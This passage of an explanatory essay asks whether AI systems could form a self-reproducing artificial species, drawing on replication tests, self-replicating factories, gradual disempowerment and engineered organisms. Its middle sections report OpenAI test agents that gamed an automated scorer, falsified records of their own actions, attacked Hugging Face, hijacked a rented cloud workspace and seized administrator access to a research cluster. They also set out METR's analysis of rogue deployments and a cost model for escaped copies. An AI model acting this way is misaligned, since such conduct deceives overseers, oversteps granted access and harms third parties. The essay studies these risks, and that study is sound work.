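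The institute's published scores cover models released up to October 2025, so they probably understate what models can do a year later. In mid-2025 the best models completed just over 40 per cent of the institute's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. METR uses a different measure, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. By spring 2026 it had put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Persistence requires completing longer tasks, but getting better at writing software doesn't by itself make it easier for a model to deal with identity checks or cloud companies' security teams.

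### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 many agents acted together for several days outside their instructions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. Because there was so much material, they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

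On 8 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI says that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

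Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a software store that they all used, and one started leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents in all joined this message board. Within four hours they found a general way to produce the hidden text (Greenblatt, 2026), but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which METR thinks they did mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the text had been obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

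When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them soon took part. They recognised the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought the research would help everyone on the board. They also divided up the work. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and others recruited volunteers for risky experiments.

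METR's findings also make the agents' concealment look less sinister. Agents falsified some record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. When they gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The falsifications the investigators found were small trials, though they warn that they could have missed better ones.

OpenAI traces the behaviour back to 12 May, when an agent left the first note for others during training. An internal team saw some of this activity later that month, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, and agents built another within days. On 20 July, almost ten weeks after the first note, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

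OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it might be the last one people get. The incident is certainly a warning about how agents behave in large groups, but it is a warning about a new species only if something was reproducing.

### Was there a lineage?

The agents were not a lineage by Lewontin's conditions. They varied, since they had different tasks and ran on more than one model. Something like heredity also occurred when the agent that started the main board shared its research with a later agent, which METR describes as its designated successor. But the later agent was not its offspring, because OpenAI had launched it to work on the same task, and it found the board on its own.

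The agents did not differ in reproductive success. An agent that contributed a good idea left no more descendants than one that did nothing, because OpenAI's experiments determined how many agents there were. Many runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators that METR identified. The coordinators had no descendants to replace them, and the attack lost momentum.

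The techniques on the board came closer to evolving than the agents did. Agents adopted techniques that worked, modified them and posted the new versions, so the methods for falsifying records became more sophisticated over several days. This small case of cultural evolution let the group keep knowledge after the agents that had found it were gone, which makes a group more dangerous even if none of its members reproduces. But the techniques lasted only as long as the board, and they depended on OpenAI to keep supplying agents to read it.

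Selection may also have acted earlier, during training. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed forbidden parts of their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. Serious cases of unauthorised communication also became more frequent over a training run. Reinforcement changes the weights, so every later agent that runs on those weights inherits the change. OpenAI says only that the reinforced probing "may have contributed" to what happened in July. If it did, this is a real example of controlled breeding favouring an unwanted trait, as in the earlier example of the evasive agents.

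The agents did not behave as if they were trying to stay alive. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task, and several crashed or ended their own runs while gathering information for the others. METR attributes this partly to the agents' general inclination to help their peers. In this case, the behavior supports Boudry's doubts about a survival drive, though his opponents can reply that the agents did a great deal of damage without one.

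The agents did run code on computers outside OpenAI. They took over a workspace that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and used it to reach the internet more easily. But running a few commands on someone else's machine is much easier than running a large model there. The agents that METR counted came from OpenAI's own experiments, so OpenAI was supplying the weights and computing time for an attack it did not know about.

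### How much of its successor can a model build?

AI systems contribute most visibly to reproduction by helping to build the next model. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. However, people supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in reporting a high figure, although a high figure gives regulators a reason to worry.

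Claude can lead a quarter of the work on a successor without making a quarter of the contribution, because some pieces of work matter more than others. For example, a project can involve a hundred small studies that Claude runs from start to finish and one decision by a person about which model to train.

The figures for code have a similar limitation. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people's review of the code has now become the bottleneck. Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

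1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

If writing code used to take 40 per cent of the researchers' time and now goes ten times faster, the whole job goes about 1.6 times faster. Even if writing code took no time at all, the job would go less than 1.7 times faster, because the other 60 per cent would still take as long as before. This fits Anthropic's statements in its August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that the work was going twice as fast.

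Other evidence suggests that AI is progressing quickly on well-defined parts of research. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is easier than deciding what is worth investigating, because other researchers have already chosen the question and answered it.

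Anthropic describes three possible futures, according to The Decoder. Progress might stall, AI might make research far more productive while people keep control of its direction, or AI systems might take over the whole process of improving themselves. Anthropic places itself on the second path. On that path, people still decide which models have successors, so the breeding remains controlled however much of the work Claude does. The danger is that people will approve designs and data they no longer understand, and that these will pass a model's unwanted traits to its successor.

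### A population that has to pay its way

Suppose that an AI system did manage to copy itself outside its owner's control, and that it paid for its computers with money it earned. Whether its numbers grew would depend on its finances and on how quickly people shut it down. If each copy spends all its profit on making more copies, then

growth per day = (income − running cost) / cost of starting a copy − shutdown rate

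Here income and running cost are per copy per day, and the shutdown rate is the fraction of copies that people remove each day. In an invented example, each copy earns $30 a day and costs $24 a day to run, leaving $6. Starting a new copy costs $60, so ten copies can together afford one more each day, and the population grows by 10 per cent a day before any shutdowns. If people shut down 5 per cent of the copies each day, the population grows by 5 per cent a day, doubling in about two weeks and reaching about 130 times its original size after 100 days. If people shut down 12 per cent instead, it shrinks by 2 per cent a day and halves in about five weeks.

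Small changes in the other numbers matter just as much.

| What changes from the first example | New copies per day | Shutdowns per day | Net growth per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Shutdown rate rises to 12% | 10% | 12% | −2% |
| Income falls to $27 | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Starting a copy costs $120 | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Running cost falls to $18 | 20% | 5% | 15% |

A 10 per cent fall in income is enough to stop the growth, because profit started at only a fifth of income. Income would probably fall as the population grew, since the copies would compete with one another and with legally run AI systems for the same paid work. If every 1,000 copies reduced each copy's income by $1 a day, the population would level off at 3,000. But cheaper computing would help the copies as much as it helps any other business.

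A copy on a hijacked computer has no running costs, so in the first example it could spend all $30 on new copies, and people would need to remove half the population every day to stop it growing. But the computer's owner has a reason to look for whatever is slowing it down. A company that rents out computers has less reason to investigate a paying customer, so a population that earns its money honestly might last longer than one that relies on theft.

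The formula also assumes that copies are shut down one at a time. But copies that share a payment account, a cloud company or a security flaw can all disappear together. Suppose people remove 4 per cent of copies a day individually, and each day there is also a 1 per cent chance that they find and remove every copy at once. Average growth is almost the same as before, but the population has less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting a year. To persist, a population would have to spread across companies and countries, which would make each copy harder to set up.

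Nobody knows what it would cost an escaped system to start a new copy, how often its copies would be shut down, or how much they would earn. The replication tests give some evidence about the cost of starting a copy, and their tasks about lasting access give some evidence about the shutdown rate. Models are already fairly good at getting money in simplified tests, but this is poor evidence that thousands of copies could earn a steady income from customers who can choose a legal competitor.

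### METR's view of rogue deployments

AI agents running secretly inside an AI company would avoid most of these expenses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the danger of such "rogue deployments" within AI companies, defining them as sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The agents would not have to steal the weights or earn money, because the company's computers already hold the weights and the company pays for the electricity. In the population model, both the running cost and the cost of a new copy are close to zero for the agents, so growth depends on how much spare computing they can use before somebody notices.

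Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against security measures. Models in the replication tests likewise did better at getting started than at persisting. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

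METR acknowledges weaknesses in the assessment. A company could withdraw without outsiders knowing, and could remove private information from the published version. METR also depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the risk. These arrangements seem more likely to have led the published version to understate the risk than to overstate it.

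The Hugging Face attack four months later was not quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents on purpose, though it did not know what they were doing. However, OpenAI reports that by 19 July agents had gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. The cluster ran the virtual machines in which agents worked, so the agents controlled part of the system that was supposed to contain them. OpenAI then stopped the test runs and quarantined the main model's weights. It could do this because it still had physical and legal control of everything the agents were using.

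In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that, without more work on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents could become capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months (Associated Press, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). The July attack only partly supports this. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, about two days after they first broke in, whereas OpenAI took almost ten weeks to discover what had been going on in its own systems. It may therefore be much easier for agents to persist on their developer's computers, where people expect to see them, than on strangers' computers, millions of which they would have to hold to take over the internet.

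## Energy, factories and human labour: who depends on whom

Agents that took over every computer on the internet would still need people to fuel and repair the power stations, make the chips and replace them when they fail. Richards and colleagues base much of their case against extinction by AI on this dependence. For an AI to do without people, they argue, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, the trade in precious metals, the construction and repair of power plants, chip-making, the building of data centres, the laying of internet cables, and the logistics connecting them. Until then, they expect an intelligent AI to keep people alive. Automating the whole chain would also take a long time, and Richards and colleagues think each major step would give people a chance to intervene.

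AI's dependence on human labour is a good reason to doubt that it would suddenly massacre humanity. If an AI killed everyone tomorrow, most of its electricity would probably fail within days or weeks. This dependence is a weaker reason to doubt that humans could lose control, because people can be needed without having power. Plantation owners in the Americas depended on the labour of the people they enslaved, and for that reason stopped them from leaving. An AI would similarly need electricians and chip engineers, and the farmers, doctors and teachers who support them, but none of these people would have to be free.

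An artificial species that needed human labour would lose that reason to preserve people once machines could do the work. A system that planned ahead might cooperate until then, so people could not predict from years of good behaviour what it would do afterwards. A lineage shaped by selection alone, as rabies is, could not plan to preserve anyone.

Richards and colleagues consider whether an AI might manipulate people into building power plants for it. They recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation and developing software against it, as companies already do with phishing. But nobody has to trick companies into building power plants and data centres for AI, because the companies expect to profit from them. Profit also motivates the later steps. A driverless mine in Australia and an automated port in China look like ordinary investments, and neither owner is deciding whether machines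 should be able to do without humanity. The checkpoints will help only if somebody watches the whole chain and has the authority to stop it.

### How a factory could copy itself

Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton included what he called a universal constructor, which could build anything it had a description of. In the version he explained to general audiences, the automaton worked in a stockroom full of ready-made parts. He had solved the logical problem of self-reproduction but left out the industry needed to make the parts. A rabbit needs no such industry, since it can make another rabbit from little more than grass, water and air.

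Engineers measure the gap by closure, the share of parts, materials and energy that a self-reproducing system can supply for itself. The best-known attempt to design for high closure was a 1980 NASA summer study at the University of Santa Clara, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). The team proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon, where robots would mine the soil, refine it, make parts and assemble a second factory that could do the same. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the idea of self-replicating robots already had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters". NASA never built the factory, though Freitas (1981) thought that existing theory and automation made it possible to design. *Feasibility*, a section of the study's report, warned that building one would be "tremendously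 complicated and difficult".

The team found that complete self-sufficiency could make a lunar factory impractically slow to copy itself. American industry commonly used 84 chemical elements, and the factory could in principle extract all of them from lunar soil. But some are so rare there that the factory would have to process enormous quantities of soil, and making one copy would take between 100 and 1,000 years. A practical design would therefore have to use fewer elements. It would also have to make all its own parts. To prove that it could, engineers would have to list every part, down to the screws, springs and washers, and show that the factory could make enough of each.

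Suppose a 100-tonne factory has 96 per cent closure by mass, meaning it makes 96 tonnes of each copy itself and imports the other 4. If every factory makes one copy a year, there will be 1,024 factories after ten years, and people will have delivered 1,023 × 4 = 4,092 tonnes of parts. If people deliver only 40 tonnes a year, the factories can make at most ten copies a year, so their number will stop doubling once it reaches 16, and there will be only 76 after ten years. If people stop the deliveries, the factories cannot make any more copies.

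| Closure by mass | Imports per 100-tonne copy | Most new factories a year on 40 tonnes of imports |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 4 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 10 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 40 |
| 100% | none | no limit from imports |

A factory with less than 100 per cent closure can therefore grow exponentially only while somebody keeps increasing its supply of missing parts. Measuring closure by mass understates the remaining gap. A factory can cast beams and cut gears with fairly simple tools, so the missing 4 per cent would consist of the things that are hardest to make, above all computer chips. A chip weighs a few grams, but the most advanced chip factories cost well over ten billion dollars and need extremely pure chemicals from specialised suppliers. One of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips weighs more than the whole lunar seed. Going from 96 to 100 per cent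 could therefore require a factory many times larger than the original.

A later plan, *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), would raise closure in stages. It describes a lunar industry that could start with as little as 12 tonnes of equipment, landed over about 20 years. People would operate the machines from a distance at first and import what they could not make. Each generation of equipment would make more of the next until the industry needed nothing from Earth. By then, it would have anywhere from 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots to 40,000 tonnes and as many as 100,000 robots. These figures come from simple modelling. On Earth, too, gradual closure is the more plausible route for machines.

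Unlike a lunar factory, an AI lineage on Earth could buy whatever it could not make. No country makes all the parts of its own computers either. A lineage with money would have to make everything itself only if every supplier refused to deal with it, and a supplier that refused would lose the sale to one that did not. The lineage's physical dependence on people would therefore let them block it, but only if they acted together.

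### Robots and factories in 2026

The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots since 2001, in a plant that can run for weeks without workers inside. The plant is far from reproducing itself, because other factories supply the chips, motors and metal, and people design the products and repair the plant. No company runs the whole chain from ore to working computer without people. By 2024, factories worldwide had more than four million industrial robots, but most of these repeat a few movements in a space engineers have arranged for them. Humanoid robots, which could in principle do jobs designed for people, have only recently begun working in car plants and warehouses.

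Richards and colleagues expected robotics to remain well behind AI, because software copies almost instantly and computers can optimise it automatically, whereas somebody has to build each robot. Since they wrote, developers have trained AI models that turn camera images and spoken instructions into a robot's movements. A skill that one robot learns can now be copied to thousands of others as a file, which weakens part of their argument. The rest still holds, because motors, gearboxes and batteries take time to make, and a robot that drops a part can break it. Robots already in factories may therefore improve in sudden jumps, while their numbers grow only as fast as industry can build more.

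### Robots that evolve

Some researchers want robots to improve by evolution, and Ágoston Eiben and three colleagues explain how in *Robot Evolution*. A digital file specifies a robot's body and control software, much as DNA specifies an organism. Robots that do well at a task become parents, and a computer mixes their files or changes them at random. A 3D printer then makes the offspring's body, and industrial robot arms add ready-made processors, batteries, sensors and motors. In 2005, researchers built robots that could assemble replicas of themselves, but the replicas were identical and so could not evolve. By 2019, the Autonomous Robot Evolution project could build robots from inherited files without manual labour.

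Eiben and colleagues foresee three dangers. Robots might multiply in such numbers that they use up space, energy or materials. They might do their job in a harmful way, such as by cutting up car tyres for rubber. Or they might become so much more capable than people that they end up arranging people's lives, as parents do for children.

They suggest allowing reproduction only in a central facility, where people could count the robots, test each new one and shut the process down. People could also control the supply of some component that every robot needs. They think it very unlikely that robots would find another way to reproduce, and worry more that evolving robots would stop reporting what they do.

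The store of components already provides this kind of protection. In 2021, no 3D printer could make a complete robot with its own processor and battery, though Eiben and colleagues regarded this as a temporary problem. They also claim that animal-level intelligence could be enough to cause serious harm, which is plausible, since locusts cause famines. But locusts get everything they need from the plants they eat. A robot with a locust's intelligence could not make a battery, so a plague of such robots would need a sophisticated industry to keep supplying them.

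### Nanomachines

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined avoiding this industry by building things from individual atoms. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If each assembler copied itself every 1,000 seconds, one would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. Drexler warned that tough replicators able to feed on ordinary living matter could outcompete natural bacteria and destroy the biosphere within days. This became known as the "grey goo" scenario.

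The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, doubted that assemblers could work at all. He argued that their fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat to manipulate single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler rejected this objection but revised his own warning for a different reason. In a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that manufacturers would have no use for free-roaming replicators, because a desktop factory with fixed machinery, running on prepared chemicals, would be simpler and more efficient. To survive in the wild, a replicator would also have to find food, digest it and move around, and these abilities would be useless to a manufacturer. Runaway replication would therefore require deliberate design, and Drexler and Phoenix considered other misuse, such as new weapons, a more pressing danger.

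Drexler's revision makes an accident much less likely, but it doesn't rule out building a self-replicating machine. It also suggests deliberately keeping closure low as a general safety rule. A factory that runs only on chemicals people prepare for it can make useful things but can't sustain itself on materials from its surroundings. Commercial pressure favours low closure, because buying a part is usually cheaper than building a machine that can make everything.

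### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reverse the dependence argument by asking what would happen to people if economies, governments and cultures no longer needed their work. They argue that humans could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI escaped, attacked anyone or tried to gain power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People deliberately steer institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human labour and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, although it is easy to overlook because institutions have always depended on people.

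People can usually buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all gain from supplying it. Customers can pay mainly because other people need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose most of that income unless governments redistributed it.

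Kulveit and colleagues, like Hendrycks, expect competition to drive the change. A company can copy an AI in minutes but must wait years for a person to acquire the same skill. Hiring people also brings taxes and safety rules, few of which apply to AI. Students and employers may stop investing in skills that they expect machines to acquire, which would make people less competitive even before the machines arrive. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while, then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

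A similar change could affect governments. They have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate people and often to grant them political rights. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and it could also use AI to influence what they believed.

Culture has had a comparable safeguard, because ideas have needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could also create and pass on ideas, a belief could spread even if it harmed every person it reached. Kulveit and colleagues see a small precedent in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and those posts became training data for later models. Models from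 other companies then took on the same personality after a few lines of prompting, although none of the companies had intended this.

These changes could reinforce one another. For example, people might ask their government to protect their jobs, but companies enriched by AI could spend some of their profits persuading politicians and the public against it. Making each AI do what its owner wants would not solve the problem, because the owners would still be competing. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

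### How growing richer could leave people with less

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first could lead to the second, and it can happen while people's incomes are rising. Suppose people initially receive all the income in the economy. Their total income then grows by 2 per cent a year and the whole economy by 10 per cent, with machines responsible for the difference. After 30 years, people's income is 1.8 times its original level (1.02^30), but the economy is 17.4 times its original size (1.10^30), so people receive only about 10 per cent of all income.

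People can afford more of the goods that machines make cheaply, such as films or medicines, than before. But nobody can make more land. If its price rises in line with the economy, people can afford only about a tenth as much land as at the start. The same could happen with energy and some raw materials if supply fails to keep up. Producing food takes land, energy and raw materials, so food could become expensive even in a very rich economy. The owners of data centres and factories can outbid farmers for land, so they don't have to take it by force.

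The growth rates are invented, and governments could prevent this outcome by taxing machines, reserving land for people or giving everyone a share in AI companies. The argument therefore depends on whether people would still have enough influence to get these policies adopted.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would resist gradual disempowerment (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). He mainly objects that accounts of it treat technology as the force that drives history and people as having no control over it. These accounts describe many feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process down. They also leave out conflict, although workers, voters and governments have often fought over new technology. He borrows the military historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as an open door, which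 people can decline to walk through.

Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Expectations about AI could likewise cause strikes, bans or political upheaval long before AI can replace most workers. He calls such a disruption a "social singularity" and argues that the most serious ones may come from these reactions as well as from AI itself.

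This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment is the default course of history. It is a weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues' main point, which is about how much resistance can achieve. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. If machines can do the same work, the employer can ignore the strikers. The outcome may then depend on whether people resist while their labour still matters. Jedlička's point about expectations gives some reason to hope that they will, but also a reason to fear violent conflict in the meantime.

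Oil-producing countries offer a partial test. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait have long paid for most public spending with oil money, and their rulers have given citizens generous services but limited political power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive, at least for some decades, when a government no longer needs much of its citizens' money. The test is only partial because all three governments still need people to serve as soldiers, police officers and officials. A government with machines for those jobs would have even less reason to compromise with its citizens.

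In this scenario, companies and governments would order every new copy, so reproduction would count as controlled breeding until a very late stage. People could still lose control, because buyers would choose systems that helped them compete, and no buyer would be choosing for humanity as a whole.

### The complex cell as a model for merging

Evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have proposed that humans and AI could stop being separate competitors. In the opening of their 2025 article, reproduced in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025), they compare the growing interdependence of people and AI with the origin of the complex cell. Around two billion years ago, a bacterium and another kind of microbe, an archaeon, began living together. Over time they became so dependent on each other that they reproduced as one cell. All animals and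 plants descend from that partnership, and the bacterium's descendants, the mitochondria, still supply most of their cells' energy.

Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition. Natural selection begins to act on the whole, as it did when single cells became multicellular bodies. Chromosomes and insect colonies arose in comparable ways. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of such a transition in AI's influence on people's partner choice, careers and education, and in people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. They do not claim that people and AI have already made the transition. In the partnership they imagine, humans would provide energy and reproduction, and AI would handle information.

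Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already explained how selection might begin to act on a human and an AI as a pair. Suppose everyone has a personal AI that learns from its owner, and parents copy theirs onto a new device for each child. Children then inherit both genes and an AI that resembles their parents' AI. If some combinations of genes and AI help people raise more children, those combinations become more common. The AI does not need to be part of anyone's body or able to copy itself, as long as a law or custom makes parents copy it.

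Rainey supports the general principle with an experiment on bacteria. His colleagues put red and green fluorescent strains together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose the 30 wells whose mixture was closest to half and half, used two samples from each to start new wells, and discarded the rest. Green bacteria grew faster, and when the researchers chose wells at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they selected for an even mixture, both strains survived. Selection on the pair had overcome competition between the strains. But the researchers imposed this strict selection from outside, so the experiment doesn't show that humans and AI would form a stable partnership by themselves.

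Rainey expects some readers to object that people have also evolved alongside hammers, which nobody considers part of a new organism. He answers that a hammer can't learn from its user and respond, so it can't adapt to a particular person as an AI can. He also worries that a government or religious group could alter the AIs that children inherit to serve its own aims.

### Companies that have offspring

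The family version of the proposal faces two problems that the comparison with hammers does not address. First, a company that updates everyone's AI at once would replace what children had inherited from their parents, leaving selection with few differences to act on. Second, human generations are long. If one kind of human-AI pair had 10 per cent more children than another, its numbers relative to the other would double in about seven generations, or roughly two centuries. AI developers replace their models many times in a single childhood. Rainey called such transitions "imminently realizable". That may be true of passing on the devices, but it is hard to believe of any large evolutionary effect.

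*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes a faster possibility. Companies vary and compete, but they do not normally have offspring that resemble them. If a company's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions were all stored in an AI system, somebody could copy the system elsewhere, and the copy could recruit staff and run a similar company. Companies that did this well would spread. If each produced one offspring a year, the same 10 per cent advantage would double their relative numbers in about seven years. Rainey expects such companies to hire and keep people who comply with the AI's routines.

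Such companies would meet the earlier test for a composite that belongs to an artificial species. Franchises such as fast-food chains already come close, with a manual in place of the AI. Their spread has not created a new form of life, partly because the parent company decides where branches open and can close them. The danger would grow if the AI made those decisions and the law let it own the business.

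Rainey also considers AI systems that never reproduce but affect which people do well, and AI lineages that reproduce on their own and then form partnerships with humans. But an independent lineage might never become a partner. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, cancer cells have evolved the ability to pass from one animal to another, becoming parasites with their own line of descent. Rainey uses these cancers to show that something a lineage produces can escape from it, though he calls his analysis of humans and AI speculative. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, which introduced the journal issue containing his 2023 paper, also called this line of enquiry more speculative than the others.

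### Threat or partnership?

Hochberg says that a merger would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many earlier transitions reduced the independence of the parts but produced more complex and stable organisms. The organisms did benefit, but the parts often lost a great deal. Mitochondria have lost almost all their genes, and the cell's nucleus now controls most of what they do. Rainey warns that humans could likewise become an "essential but subordinate" part of the new individual, and that having created AI would not protect them. Unlike cells, people have plans and preferences, so a partnership could succeed in evolutionary terms and still take control away from the humans in it.

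A merger might also be much shallower than the comparison with cells suggests. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, supplements Rainey and Hochberg's theory by pointing out that relying on something does not make it part of one's mind. A driver may be lost without a navigation system, but it remains an outside aid. Shi argues that a person and an AI would form a single thinking individual only if they maintained shared memories of events, revised them together and used them across many kinds of thought. Nobody has shown that this happens. Evolution does not require a shared mind, however, so a company that reproduced could be a single unit of selection even if its staff and its AI had no common understanding.

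Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence because nobody will need them, whereas Rainey's composite keeps people because it needs them. The two forecasts could describe successive stages. While machines lack closure, a company run by AI has to include people, and selection favours companies that manage them well. Once machines can supply everything themselves, a company without people might do better. Biology also has a precedent for this second stage. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of chinchillas, descends from cells with mitochondria but has lost them completely. It can get energy without them where it lives, and it acquired genes from bacteria for the one other mitochondrial function it still needed.

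## Engineered living organisms

A bacterium can make all of its own parts, which engineers could not design a lunar factory to do. *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, can copy itself from sugar, salts and water in about an hour. The copy inherits its DNA, and bacteria already evolve by natural selection in the wild. An engineered bacterium would therefore be the most literal kind of artificial species. It could multiply without anyone first automating a mine or a chip plant, and it could escape human control through a leaking filter or a dropped flask.

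It is uncertain whether an engineered organism could feed itself outside the laboratory, and whether it would do much harm there. This differs from AI, where it is still uncertain whether the systems could reproduce without human help.

### Harm without intentions

Doctors call anything that causes an infectious disease an "agent", but the word doesn't imply intent. A bacterium is hardly an agent in the sense that matters for AI. It can swim towards sugar, but it makes no plans and doesn't know that people exist. James Smith directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises discussions about bacteria built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. He told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that such a bacterium would only need to grow to cause harm.

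The long dispute over whether machines could acquire a drive to survive therefore has no counterpart for engineered organisms. A bacterium can't deceive the people who test it or plan for what they will do next, but nobody can train, threaten or bargain with it either. Natural selection can still produce bacteria that get past a defence.

### What laboratories have made so far

In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California reported a bacterium with a synthetic genome of only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow independently in a laboratory. It is fragile and needs a nutrient-rich broth. Biologists at Indiana University later let a close relative of it evolve for about 2,000 generations. Removing genes had roughly halved the relative's fitness, and natural selection restored it. Engineered organisms therefore keep evolving after they are built, and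 a weakness that designers build in may not last. But the cells recovered in the same rich broth, so the experiment gives no reason to think they could live anywhere else.

The Californian researchers also started from a living cell. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), which summarises a meeting of British experts, notes that nobody knows how to turn separate molecules into a working cell that copies itself.

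In 2021, Michael Levin and his colleagues reported that xenobots, organisms they had made from frog cells, could reproduce by pushing loose frog cells into piles as they swam in a dish. Some of the piles developed into new xenobots. The process usually stopped within two generations, but it lasted for up to four when the researchers gave the parents a better shape, somewhat like Pac-Man, that an AI program had suggested. The offspring were ordinary balls of cells that did not inherit this shape, so natural selection could not act on it. The researchers also had to supply the loose cells, which a xenobot would not find in a pond.

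AI can also write genomes. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used AI models to design complete genomes for a small virus that infects bacteria and is harmless to people. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses, some of which outgrew the natural virus in the laboratory. The researchers had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the models' training data. They also supplied plenty of suitable bacteria, which are much harder for a virus to find in the wild.

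None of these creations seems likely to become a wild species. The case that worries many biologists is one that nobody has made.

### Mirror-image molecules

Many molecules come in a left-handed and a right-handed form. The two forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but they are mirror images that, like a pair of gloves, cannot be turned to match. Chemists call this handedness chirality. Life on Earth almost always uses just one form of each molecule. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars.

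Handedness matters because molecules in living things work by fitting together. An enzyme that breaks down ordinary, right-handed glucose doesn't fit the left-handed kind. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that people can taste left-handed glucose but cannot use it as food. Chemists already make mirror-image molecules for research, and some could become good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

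Unlike a mirror molecule in a medicine, a mirror bacterium could multiply, because it would be a whole cell whose reversed parts fit together as the parts of an ordinary cell do. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains why nature has never produced one from existing life. Evolution works in small steps, but a cell's parts would all have to be reversed at once, because a cell with only some of them reversed wouldn't work.

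### The warning of December 2024

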